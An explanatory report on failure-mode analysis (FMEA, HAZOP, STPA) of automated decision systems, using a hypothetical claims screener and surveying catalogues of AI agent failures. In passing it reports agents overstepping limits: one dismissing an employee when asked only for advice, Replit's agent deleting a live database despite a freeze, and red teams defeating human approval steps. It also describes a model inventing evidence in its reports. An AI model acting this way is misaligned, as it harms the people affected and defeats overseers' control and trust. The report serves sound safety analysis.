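# Failure-mode analysis of automated decision systems: inversion, overuse, underuse and wrong outputs that look right

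## What a failure mode is, and the four kinds examined here

Failure-mode analysis means listing the ways a system can go wrong, finding out which occur, and deciding what to do about each. Engineers have long applied it to hardware such as valves, engines and electrical circuits. It also applies to automated decision systems, which are software or machines that choose or carry out an action without a person deciding each case. Examples include a program that screens insurance claims, the computer that steers a rocket, and an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or code.

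A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system departs from its intended function. The analysis therefore starts by stating what the system should do, and in which conditions, precisely enough that somebody can check an output against the statement. "Hold a claim if its documents contradict the customer's account, and otherwise pay it" is precise enough, but "reduce fraud" is too vague because nobody can check a single decision against it.

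### A system that screens claims

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, 200 of them fraudulent. A screening system either pays each claim or holds it for a human investigator, and it writes a short file giving its reasons. The base rate is the share of all cases that really call for the action, which here is a hold, so it is 2%. The system holds 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the valid ones.

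| | Held | Paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Valid claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

An investigator who works through the 670 held claims will find fraud in 180 of them, or 27%. The other 490 belong to honest customers who are waiting for their money. The insurer's own records would be missing one number in the table, the 20 fraudulent claims that the system paid, because these look like any other payment in the accounts.

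### Faults, errors and failures

Suppose a programmer at the insurer assumes that every bill puts the day before the month. A customer whose policy began on 15 March sends in an American medical bill dated 04/03, meaning 3 April. The system stores the date as 4 March, which is before the policy began, and puts a valid claim on hold.

Engineers have a name for each link in this chain. A common reference is the ISO/IEC/IEEE dictionary *Systems and software engineering* (2017), standard 24765. Its leading definition of an error is a "human action that produces an incorrect result", which fits the programmer's assumption. A fault is the manifestation of an error in software, here the line of code that reads the date. A failure, such as the needless hold, occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within limits set beforehand. The failure mode is the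 "physical or functional manifestation of a failure", and the dictionary's examples are slow operation, incorrect outputs and a complete stop. For the insurer, the failure mode is "holds a valid claim".

An analyst can describe a failure mode without having seen the code. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives examples that don't include a reason for the failure, such as a valve that "does not open" or a program's timer that runs out too early.

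The 2017 dictionary has no separate entry for the reasons for a failure or for its results, but the IEC's Electropedia covers both. Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024) defines a cause as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure", which can arise at any point from specification to maintenance. The entry *failure effect* (2015) defines an effect as a consequence of the failure, inside or beyond the failed item. The cause of the needless hold is the date rule together with the arrival of an American bill. The effects are that a customer is left without money and an investigator loses an hour.

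Confusing these levels leads to bad repairs. Several faults can produce the same failure mode, and ISO/IEC/IEEE call these "equivalent faults". If the system also misreads blurred scans, it will keep holding valid claims after the programmer corrects the date rule. One fault can also produce different failures in different circumstances. If the treatment had really taken place before the policy began, the same line of code might have moved the date the other way, and the system would have paid a claim it should have held.

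These terms are used inconsistently, *error* most of all. The 2017 dictionary gives it three meanings: a human mistake, the gap between a computed value and the true one, and a wrong state inside the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses it for the wrong internal state. In this usage, the error is the stored date of 4 March, the fault is whatever people judge to have caused it, and the failure is the moment when the system's service to its users stops being correct. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

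The IEC orders the terms differently, with Electropedia defining a failure as an event that results in a fault. This suits a pump, which seizes and is then in a faulty state. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) also allows a fault to come from an earlier deficiency in specification or design, which is where software faults begin. A separate entry, Electropedia's *failure* (2020), notes that its definition does not apply to items made only of software. In control engineering, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent interruption and a malfunction as an intermittent irregularity. By that definition, the hold on the American bill would not count as a failure.

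Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and asks people who assess AI systems to adopt the 2017 definitions. Those are a sensible default, though the wording may change, because a draft of the next edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* was approved in September 2025 to go forward as a final draft. Khlaaf also points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic. They have a definite cause and persist until someone changes the design, so the insurer's system will mishandle the next American bill in the same way as the last.

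Definitions of failure differ on what a system must depart from to have failed. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition includes an "externally visible deviation from the system's specification", while Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for. A system can meet its specification in every detail and still fail its users because the specification described the job wrongly, and people may notice only when they see the consequences. If the insurer's specification required a hold on every claim above £5,000, thousands of needless holds could comply with it. Measuring failure against the system's purpose is more useful to an analyst, although, as Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge, it makes failures partly a matter of judgement and open to dispute.

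### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Avižienis and colleagues describe failure modes from four viewpoints: whether the content or the timing of the output was wrong, whether the system detected the failure, whether all users saw the same thing, and how serious the consequences were. A failure is signalled when a mechanism that checks the output detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled when no warning comes. The checking mechanism has failure modes of its own, since it can raise a false alarm or give no warning of a real failure.

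When the insurer's system reports that it cannot read a receipt, the failure is signalled, and the insurer can send the receipt to a clerk the same afternoon. If the system misreads a receipt and pays it, the failure is unsignalled, and the insurer may never notice the error.

In the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues, *silent failure* means that the system delivers nothing at all, like a machine on a network that stops sending messages. From here on, the term covers any failure that raises no signal anyone acts on. This includes a failure whose only warning goes into a log nobody opens, which counts as a signalled failure under the 2004 definition.

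### Inversion, overuse, underuse and outputs that look right

In an inversion, the system does the opposite of what its designers intended. Suppose the screening model scores each claim from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest, but the program that acts on the score treats 100 as the most suspicious. The system then holds the safest claims and pays the riskiest.

A single decision is not enough to show that the system is inverted. The system has only two actions, so any wrong decision is the opposite of the right one, and a valid claim on hold looks the same whether the system is overcautious or inverted. The difference appears across many claims, because an inverted system is less likely to hold a claim as the signs of fraud increase.

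Overuse is taking an action more than the situation warrants, and underuse is not taking it when the situation calls for it. An insurer whose system held 20% of valid claims would have 1,960 honest customers waiting each month. One whose system caught only 40% of the fraud would pay 120 fraudulent claims. Even the system as first described makes 490 needless holds and misses 20 frauds, and whether either number is too high depends on how bad a needless hold is compared with a missed fraud. A system can also do both at once, holding too many claims from one region and too few from another, and still hold 670 in all.

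Overuse and underuse also apply to the people who work with the system. An investigator who accepts every file without opening the documents relies on the system too much, while a colleague who ignores the files and starts each case from scratch may be relying on it too little.

A falsely correct-looking output is a wrong output that the checks in place, human or automatic, cannot detect. Suppose the system puts a claim for a damaged car on hold, and its file says that the repair invoice on page 4 is dated before the accident. Page 4 is actually a photograph of a bumper, and the documents contain no such invoice. Because the file gives a page number, a date and a plausible reason, an investigator who reads only the file has no reason to doubt it, but one who turns to page 4 sees the problem in seconds. Whether an output belongs to this kind therefore depends on the checks as much as on the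 output. A formal definition of an undetectable failure makes this dependence exact.

Inversion, overuse and underuse describe the direction in which an action was wrong. The fourth kind, a wrong output that looks right, describes whether anyone can see the error, so it can occur with any of the other three. In overuse, a system can cite an invented invoice to justify holding a valid claim. In underuse, it can report that all the documents agree when they do not, and let a fraud through. In inversion, it can give fluent grounds for suspecting its safest customers. A wrong output can also accompany a correct decision, when the claim really is fraudulent but for reasons the system never found. The hold is then right but the file is wrong, which will matter as soon as the customer contests it.

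This is a working grouping, not a standard. It has some precedent in Avižienis and colleagues, who treat the content of a failure and its detection as separate viewpoints. The three directions also resemble some of the guide words, such as "reverse", "more" and "less", that analysts apply to each function to suggest what might go wrong. The grouping does not cover everything. A system that makes the right decision a month late, or stops altogether, fits only loosely, as an underuse.

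### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the most familiar measure of a system like the insurer's, but it can hide every one of these failures. The insurer's system pays 9,310 valid claims and holds 180 fraudulent ones, so 9,490 of its 10,000 decisions are right, an accuracy of 94.9%. A system that never held a claim would stop no fraud, yet it would be right about all 9,800 valid claims and have an accuracy of 98%.

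The arithmetic is simple. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of fraud that the system catches and *f* for the share of valid claims that it holds. Then

accuracy = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

which for the insurer is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.949. Because *b* is so small, nearly all of the score comes from valid claims. Compared with doing nothing, the screening system gets 180 more fraudulent claims right and 490 more valid claims wrong, a net loss of 310 decisions, or 3.1 percentage points. To draw level while still catching 180 frauds, it could hold no more than 180 valid claims, about 1.8% of them.

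The same calculation for faulty versions of the system gives an odd ranking. The version that holds too few claims catches 40% of the fraud and holds 1% of valid claims. The one that holds too many still catches 90% of the fraud but holds 20% of valid claims. The inverted version holds the 670 claims with the fewest signs of fraud, and we assume none of them is fraudulent.

| Version | Fraudulent claims held, of 200 | Valid claims held, of 9,800 | Accuracy |
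|---|---|---|---|
| Never holds a claim | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Holds too few | 80 | 98 | 97.8% |
| As first described | 180 | 490 | 94.9% |
| Holds the safest claims | 0 | 670 | 91.3% |
| Holds too many | 180 | 1,960 | 80.2% |

Underuse raises accuracy. Inversion makes the system worse than useless but lowers accuracy by only 3.6 points, which a manager who watched accuracy alone might attribute to a bad month. Accuracy counts a needless hold and a missed fraud equally, and when fraud is rare there are far more chances to make a needless hold than to miss a fraud.

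Reporting the two rates separately solves much of this. The system as first described catches 90% of the fraud and holds 5% of valid claims, while the inverted one catches none of the fraud and holds 6.8% of valid claims, so the two are easy to tell apart. But these rates cover only the decision to hold or pay. A version that made the same 10,000 decisions but invented the evidence in every file would have the same rates and the same 94.9% accuracy.

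## Listing the ways a system could fail: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Brainstorming produces a list of failure modes but doesn't show what is missing from it. Engineers therefore use methods that apply a fixed set of prompts to every part of a system. Three common ones are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). All three depend on a clear statement of what the system should do.

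### Writing down the intended function

"Hold a claim if its documents contradict the customer's account, and otherwise pay it" lets somebody check a single decision, but it doesn't mention the file that goes with each hold. A system that invented the evidence in every file would still comply. The statement also sets no deadline and doesn't say which claims it covers. A fuller version for the insurer might be:

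1. Read the names, dates and amounts in the documents, and pass the claim to a clerk if a page is unreadable.
2. Within two working days, hold the claim if its documents contradict the customer's account, and otherwise pay it.
3. For every hold, write a file in which each reason cites a page that supports it.
4. Do this for motor, household and travel claims, including those with bills issued abroad.

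Under line 3, an invented invoice is a failure even when the claim is fraudulent and holding it is right. Under line 1, the analyst should treat sending a claim to a clerk as correct behaviour, although it was a signalled failure under the short statement. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also count it as a success when a system finds its own reasoning unsupported and refers the case to a person.

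Line 4 sets the operating conditions, which Khlaaf wants analysts to define before they assess any risk. These conditions are called the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. In the insurer's case, the words "bills issued abroad" alone might have prompted someone to ask how Americans write dates.

Khlaaf also separates what a system should do from the harm it must not cause while doing it. An automated car should move into the correct lane before a turn, but not if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. The insurer could add a similar limit, such as holding no valid claim for more than ten days.

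### FMEA: one function at a time

The US armed forces described a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and reliability engineers developed it during the 1950s to study faults in military equipment. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and carmakers were doing so by the mid-1970s. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two military standards from the previous decade.

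The analyst lists the system's functions and asks how each could go wrong. The usual prompts are broad: a function may be absent, excessive, insufficient, intermittent or unintended. For each failure mode, the analyst records the cause, the effect and any existing control that would prevent or catch it. The analyst normally assumes that only one thing has failed and that everything else, including the input, is in order.

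The team also has to choose a level of detail. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For the part of the insurer's program that reads dates, the failure mode is "reads 3 April as 4 March" and the effect is a needless hold. For the system as a whole, the needless hold is the failure mode.

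Here is one row for each of the four kinds of failure.

| Kind | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Hold or pay | Holds the safest claims and pays the riskiest | The scoring model uses 100 for "safest", but the payment program reads it as "most suspicious" | Insurer pays the fraud and honest customers wait | Monthly accuracy report |
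| Overuse | Hold or pay | Holds a valid claim | The program assumes that every date puts the day first | Customer waits and an investigator loses an hour | Investigator can release the claim |
| Underuse | Hold or pay | Pays a claim that its documents contradict | The system reads only the first invoice in a bundle | Insurer loses the money | None after payment |
| Wrong output that looks right | Write the file | Cites an invoice that is not in the documents | A language model writes plausible details, and nothing compares them with the pages | Valid claim stays on hold | Investigator reads the file |

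Teams usually then score each row for severity, occurrence and detection, but even the unscored table shows that the insurer has no control over fraudulent claims once it has paid them.

### HAZOP: guide words

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team takes one part of the design at a time, such as a pipe that should carry liquid from a tank to a reactor, and applies a series of guide words to its intended function. "No" could mean a blocked pipe, and "reverse" could mean liquid flowing back into the tank. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. According to Sulaman and colleagues, a team usually has five or six members from different disciplines, plus a leader.

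The seven basic guide words also work on software. Applied to the insurer's system, they could produce these deviations:

| Guide word | Meaning | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | The function does not happen | A claim with contradictory documents gets no hold |
| Less | Too little of it happens | The system holds only the largest suspicious claims |
| More | Too much of it happens | The system holds claims over trivial spelling differences |
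| Reverse | The opposite happens | The system holds the safest claims |
| Part of | Only some of it happens | The system holds the claim but writes no reasons |
| As well as | Something extra happens | The system also freezes the customer's other policies |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The file describes another customer's claim |

The team drops the combinations that make no sense for a given function. The exercise is useful because it produces entries such as the frozen policies, which few people would think of if asked only how a screening system might go wrong.

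### STPA: four questions about each control action

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began developing STPA in 2004 and wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018) with John Thomas. The method is based on the idea that accidents in complex systems often happen while every part is working as designed, because the parts control one another badly.

An STPA has four steps. The analyst decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, to whom, and what feedback returns. The analyst then puts four questions to every command, or control action, which Thomas (2019) sets out in an introduction to the method. Could it lead to a hazard if the controller

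- does not give the action when it is needed?
- gives the action when it is harmful?
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- stops it too soon or continues it too long?

In the final step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur. A common reason, according to Thomas (2013), is that the controller's model of what it controls is wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for software that learns by trial and error, lists writing safety requirements as a fifth step.

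For the insurer, the screening system is a controller and a hold is one of its control actions. Asking the question about duration reveals an easily overlooked failure. A hold may be right at first because a receipt is missing, but become wrong when the customer sends the receipt and nobody lifts the hold.

The number of questions grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with only five components and 20 control actions. Four questions about each action can yield 80 unsafe control actions, which can yield 320 scenarios to investigate.

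### The question that is missing from all three

The four kinds of failure match the prompts as follows:

| Kind | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Unintended function | Reverse | Given when harmful, and also not given when needed |
| Overuse | Excessive function | More, as well as | Given when harmful, or continued too long |
| Underuse | Absent or insufficient function | No, less, part of | Not given when needed, or stopped too soon |
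| Wrong output that looks right | No direct prompt | No direct prompt | No direct prompt |

HAZOP's "reverse" is the only prompt that points directly to inversion. STPA splits inversion into two findings, needless holds and missing holds, which could just as easily come from a system that is inaccurate but not inverted.

None of the three methods includes a prompt about whether a wrong output would look right. The guide word "other than" might lead a HAZOP team to write "the file cites an invoice that does not exist", but the team could stop there. FMEA comes closer because the analyst has to say what control would catch the failure, but the analyst can name a check without considering what it would reveal. In STPA, the issue comes up only in the last step, and only if the analyst asks why a controller might have a wrong model of the process it controls.

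With any of these methods, the analyst can usefully add a question to every row: if this output were wrong, what would the person or program checking it see that was different? In the FMEA table, an inverted system would be noticeable because the share of fraud among held claims would fall from 27% to zero. An investigator who opened the documents would also recognise a needless hold. But a fraudulent claim that the system has paid looks like any other payment, and a file with an invented invoice looks like any other file. The checker would see nothing different in those two cases, even though the table lists a control for the second.

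### What STPA adds in the claims example

The control for the invented invoice is an investigator who reads the file. STPA treats her as a controller too, and her control action is to release a held claim. The four questions give these results:

- **Not given when needed.** She leaves a valid claim on hold because she believes in the invoice.
- **Given when harmful.** She turns to page 4, finds a photograph of a bumper and releases the claim. It was fraudulent for a reason the system never found, and the insurer pays.
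- **Wrong timing.** She releases a valid claim after the customer has borrowed money to pay the garage.
- **Wrong duration.** This does not apply, because a release is a single act.

The FMEA row contains only the first of these. Its effect column lists a valid claim staying on hold, but not the possibility that false evidence could help a fraudster.

The last step is to work out why she might believe in the invoice. Checking a claim against its documents takes an hour, and the system holds 670 claims a month. Suppose the insurer has two investigators, with about 320 working hours a month between them. They have less than half an hour per claim, so they read the files and skip the documents. Their manager sees that they confirm most holds, concludes that the system is accurate and lowers the threshold for a hold. The system then holds more claims, and the investigators have even less time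 for each one.

In this scenario the investigators and the manager do their jobs as the insurer designed them. The trouble arises because overuse creates a queue, and the queue prevents anyone from checking the false evidence. An FMEA that assumes one failure at a time would tend to miss this combination, although a team could add the investigators to the table as a separate component. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in which no individual component appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

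STPA also leads to a different repair. An analyst with only the FMEA row might tell investigators to read more carefully. An analyst who also had the control structure might limit the number of holds, since two people can check no more than 320 a month, and base the manager's report on claims that someone has checked against the documents.

### Applications to machine learning

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether FMEA and STPA would suit machine learning. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes.

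The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. They found it easy to name failure modes but doubted that they could find them all. Some thought it hard to divide a large model into functions, because its abilities are not clearly separated inside it. They noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system. STPA does, but the practitioners struggled to decide where a control structure should end, and they expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Several asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

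These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. They are better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of how many failures the methods would find. One manager said engineering teams would need very different incentives before they would do this work themselves.

Pan and colleagues propose an FMEA for AI systems called AI-FMEA. Their table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. Each failure mode belongs to one or more of four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. For unsupported statements, for example, the warning signs are missing citations and contradictions with the sources, and the controls include checks on where information came from.

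The table is a useful starting point, particularly for agents, but an analyst would have to adapt it before using it on a particular system. It starts from types of AI failure instead of the system's functions, and some entries, such as a change in the incoming data, are causes in the sense used here. It has no entry for inversion or for a system that acts too rarely. The paper's three case studies, on self-driving cars, a classifier and errors in machine perception, illustrate statistical methods but do not test whether the table helps anyone find failures.

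STPA has been tried more directly on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied it to a system whose language models call other software, and counted the data scientists who modify those models as controllers. The six prompts in its checklist covered control actions that were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The "incorrect" prompt covers wrong outputs better than STPA's four standard questions do, but it still doesn't address whether anyone would notice them.

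*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The controllers were the language model, a program that checks its work, another that compares several models' answers, a gate that blocks or releases reports, and the engineer on call. The analysis found that a model call might go unlogged and that the tool might email a report with unresolved errors. It also found a false alarm, in which the comparison program reported total disagreement because the models had given the same things different names.

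From these findings, Tetteh and colleagues derived eight rules and linked each one to the code that enforces it. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models found all eight rules and a weaker pair found three. A program counted a rule as found if the text matched certain word patterns. The result shows that strong models can reproduce the researchers' analysis, but it cannot reveal hazards that both the researchers and the models overlooked.

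For each combination of controller, control action and question, the tool creates an empty slot, and the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. This keeps the model from overlooking a question, and it would help human analysts in the same way.

The standard control structure may also be too narrow for systems that learn. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which adds control actions from the model's development. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA gave fuller results but took longer. The researchers who proposed DeepSTPA made the comparison themselves, and we would expect a method that examines more control actions to find more hazards.

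### How many hazards each method finds

The most detailed direct comparison of FMEA and STPA concerns a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman and colleagues had one researcher analyse the system with STPA and another with FMEA, using the same documents. The FMEA researcher did not look at the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

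FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22. The researchers matched the two lists and counted 30 distinct hazards. Their table shows 11 that only STPA found, 8 that only FMEA found and 11 that both found. A diagram in the same paper gives 9 for STPA alone. The counts differ because two of the broader STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the shared hazards number 11 on the STPA list and 13 on the FMEA list.

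STPA alone would have missed 8 of the 30 hazards, and FMEA alone would have missed 11. Three of the hazards identified only by STPA involve automatic braking when it isn't needed, which is overuse. In STPA, analysts look directly for harmful actions. FMEA did identify a system that keeps running when it should stop, but not these three hazards. Only FMEA identified a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a measuring device, neither of which is a control action in the STPA. Neither method identified any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

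Only one analyst applied each method, so the difference could reflect the people as much as the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had five years in safety research. A separate question is whether different teams using the same method would agree with each other, which matters when a company ranks its failures.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, used more people and a more controlled design. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group analysed one system with FMEA, one with STPA and one with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. The researchers counted software safety requirements, the rules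 the software must follow to stay safe, rather than hazards.

| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA found about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA and took 23% longer, so the advantage per hour was small. The shares in the first column add up to 100% because they are each method's portion of the total count from all three methods. Requirements that every group missed are not included. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and each group submitted a joint list, so there are only three lists per method.

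Earlier studies tended to favour STPA more strongly. Fleming and colleagues, for example, used STPA to find 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In their own study, they found STPA and FMEA similar overall, with almost no difference in the number of software hazards each identified.

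### Choosing a method

Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it was designed for random hardware failures and examines individual components, when the harm may come from the whole system. Khlaaf prefers system-level risk assessment, with techniques such as STPA for behaviour that emerges from interactions. The objection about random failures is a strong argument against calculating failure rates for a language model, but analysts can list possible failures without scoring them, and the FMEA of the collision avoidance system found many software hazards. The objection about interactions is harder to answer, as the example of the overworked investigators shows.

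FMEA is easy to learn and puts each failure next to the control meant to stop it, which exposes gaps. HAZOP has the best prompts for finding inversion and unexpected extra actions, but we don't know how many more failures it would find because neither of the two comparisons included it. STPA is the strongest choice where people and software depend on each other, and the work is manageable if the analyst limits it to the most important control actions.

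It makes sense to combine the three methods for a system like the insurer's. Applying seven HAZOP guide words to the three functions of reading, deciding and writing the file gives 21 prompts, and the answers can go into an FMEA table. STPA can then add 16 questions about four control actions: holding a claim, paying it, releasing it and changing the threshold. The question about what a checker would see belongs beside every entry, even where the control column is already full.

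## Published catalogues of AI failures and how to test one

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA start from one system and its functions, so the results depend on what a team can imagine going wrong. A published catalogue adds failures that other people have seen or predicted in other systems. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, released by Microsoft in April 2025) includes the loss of an organisation's own knowledge. Suppose the insurer's system had screened claims for five years and its supplier then went bankrupt. The staff might no longer know how to screen a claim. A team applying guide words to "hold a claim" would probably not think of this, because the system performed that function correctly until it stopped running.

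A catalogue also gives engineers, lawyers and managers shared names for problems. Its entries are general, so it doesn't replace a fresh analysis. Most catalogues include hallucination, in which a language model presents made-up information as fact, but somebody still has to work out what that would look like in a claims file and who would notice it.

### Catalogues from expert judgement

Microsoft's first catalogue sorts failures by whether somebody meant to cause them. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed 11 intentional failures, in which an attacker tries to mislead a system, extract private data or copy the model, and six unintentional ones, such as a system that cannot adapt when its environment changes. They revised the list with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They wanted a common vocabulary partly because developers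 and lawyers often mistook machine learning failures for familiar software attacks such as data theft. Microsoft later began requiring a check for threats to machine learning before its engineers release a system that uses it.

Sorting failures by intent helps a company decide whether to call its security team, but it is less useful for describing what went wrong. The unintentional list includes both "incomplete testing", which is a cause, and "side effects", which are a symptom. The "model inversion" entry refers to an attack that recovers private data and is unrelated to inversion as defined here.

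Bryan and colleagues based the 2025 catalogue on an FMEA of existing and expected AI agents. They interviewed outside developers, reviewed designs and drew on Microsoft's own red-teaming, the deliberate search for situations that make a system fail before others encounter them. They arranged 27 failure modes in a grid. One axis separates safety failures, which harm users or society, from security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other separates ten modes that are new with agents from 17 older ones that agents make more serious.

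The grid lists "excessive agency" as a security failure, although the example involves no attacker. In the example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. A team that read only the safety half of the grid would miss this failure.

Microsoft presented the 2025 catalogue as a first version and revised it in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven modes after a year of red-teaming agents already in use. All seven concern ways outsiders can influence an agent or learn how it works, for example through its tools, other agents or material it gathers during a long session. The red team most consistently defeated the step at which a person approves an action. The tests confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and refuted others. Microsoft's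 announcement does not name the refuted ones, though doing so would have let other analysts give them less attention.

### Catalogues from incidents and traces

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that debates about AI usually assume the systems work. They searched a public repository of more than 800 past cases and kept 283 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven had failed and the failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted these into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and communication failures, such as a seller overstating what a product can do.

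The "impossible tasks" entry is valuable because the methods in the previous section have no equivalent. People carrying out an FMEA assume that some system could perform the function they are examining. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that supposedly infers criminality from a person's face. If a supplier offered the insurer a program said to spot fraudsters from their photographs, listing its failure modes would be a waste of time.

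A trace records an AI agent's steps, tool calls and outputs in sequence, a level of detail that press reports rarely provide. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used traces from teams of language-model agents to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and their collection holds more than 1,600 traces. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, such as disobeying the task; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent reported; and verification, such as approving a wrong answer.

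Two catalogues from late 2026 extend these approaches. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 failure modes from a study of more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. In one, an agent reports that a document was "not provided" when another agent has it and nobody asked for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 modes from 695 public incidents and sorts them by whether the trouble arose for the person during the interaction, after something had gone wrong, or over a longer period of use.

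### Why the lists differ

Much of the variation between catalogues comes from what they sort by. The insurer's analysts could sort four of their own failures by symptom, cause, component or harm.

| Failure | Symptom | Cause | Component | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread American bill | Valid claim held | Programmer's wrong assumption | Reading | Customer waits |
| Second invoice ignored | Fraudulent claim paid | System reads only the first invoice | Reading | Insurer loses money |
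| Invented invoice | File cites evidence that does not exist | Language model writes plausible details | Writing | Customer waits |
| Reversed score | Safest claims held, riskiest paid | Programmer's wrong assumption | Deciding | Customers wait and insurer loses money |

The American bill belongs with the reversed score if the failures are sorted by cause, with the ignored invoice if they are sorted by component, and with the invented invoice if they are sorted by harm. The programmer who has to fix the date rule will want the list sorted by component, while the manager who handles complaints will want it sorted by harm.

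Mixing these criteria in one list causes problems. *Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises earlier catalogues of agent risks for doing this, and separates where a risk comes from, how the agent's behaviour goes wrong, and what harm follows. This closely resembles the distinction between cause, failure mode and effect in an FMEA. The scheme has 8 sources, 11 failure modes and 10 harms, so its 29 labels can describe up to 880 combinations, though many would make no sense.

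The boundaries are still hard to draw. The paper's main example of a muddled list puts prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text the agent reads, beside unauthorised access. Prompt injection is a source of risk, but the paper calls unauthorised access a harm in its introduction and a form of behaviour in the next section.

The same incident can get very different labels. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the founder had repeatedly ordered a freeze on all changes.

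| Scheme | Label | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | A freeze that the software enforces, whatever the agent tries to do |
| MAST | Disobeys the task specification | Clearer instructions, or a model that follows them better |
| *Agent DoG* | Source: a failure inside the agent. Mode: unconfirmed or over-privileged action. Harm: security and system integrity | Confirmation before any destructive command, and backups |

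Wang and colleagues assigned the first label themselves, and we chose the other two based on our reading of the published definitions. The MAST label is accurate but doesn't help much here, because the founder's instructions were already clear. In *Agent DoG*, a second failure mode, "procedural deviation or inaction", fits almost as well because the agent broke an explicit rule, so two careful people could easily choose different labels.

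### Whether independent raters agree

Suppose two people read 100 traces, each decides whether the agent disobeyed its instructions, and they give the same answer for 94. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

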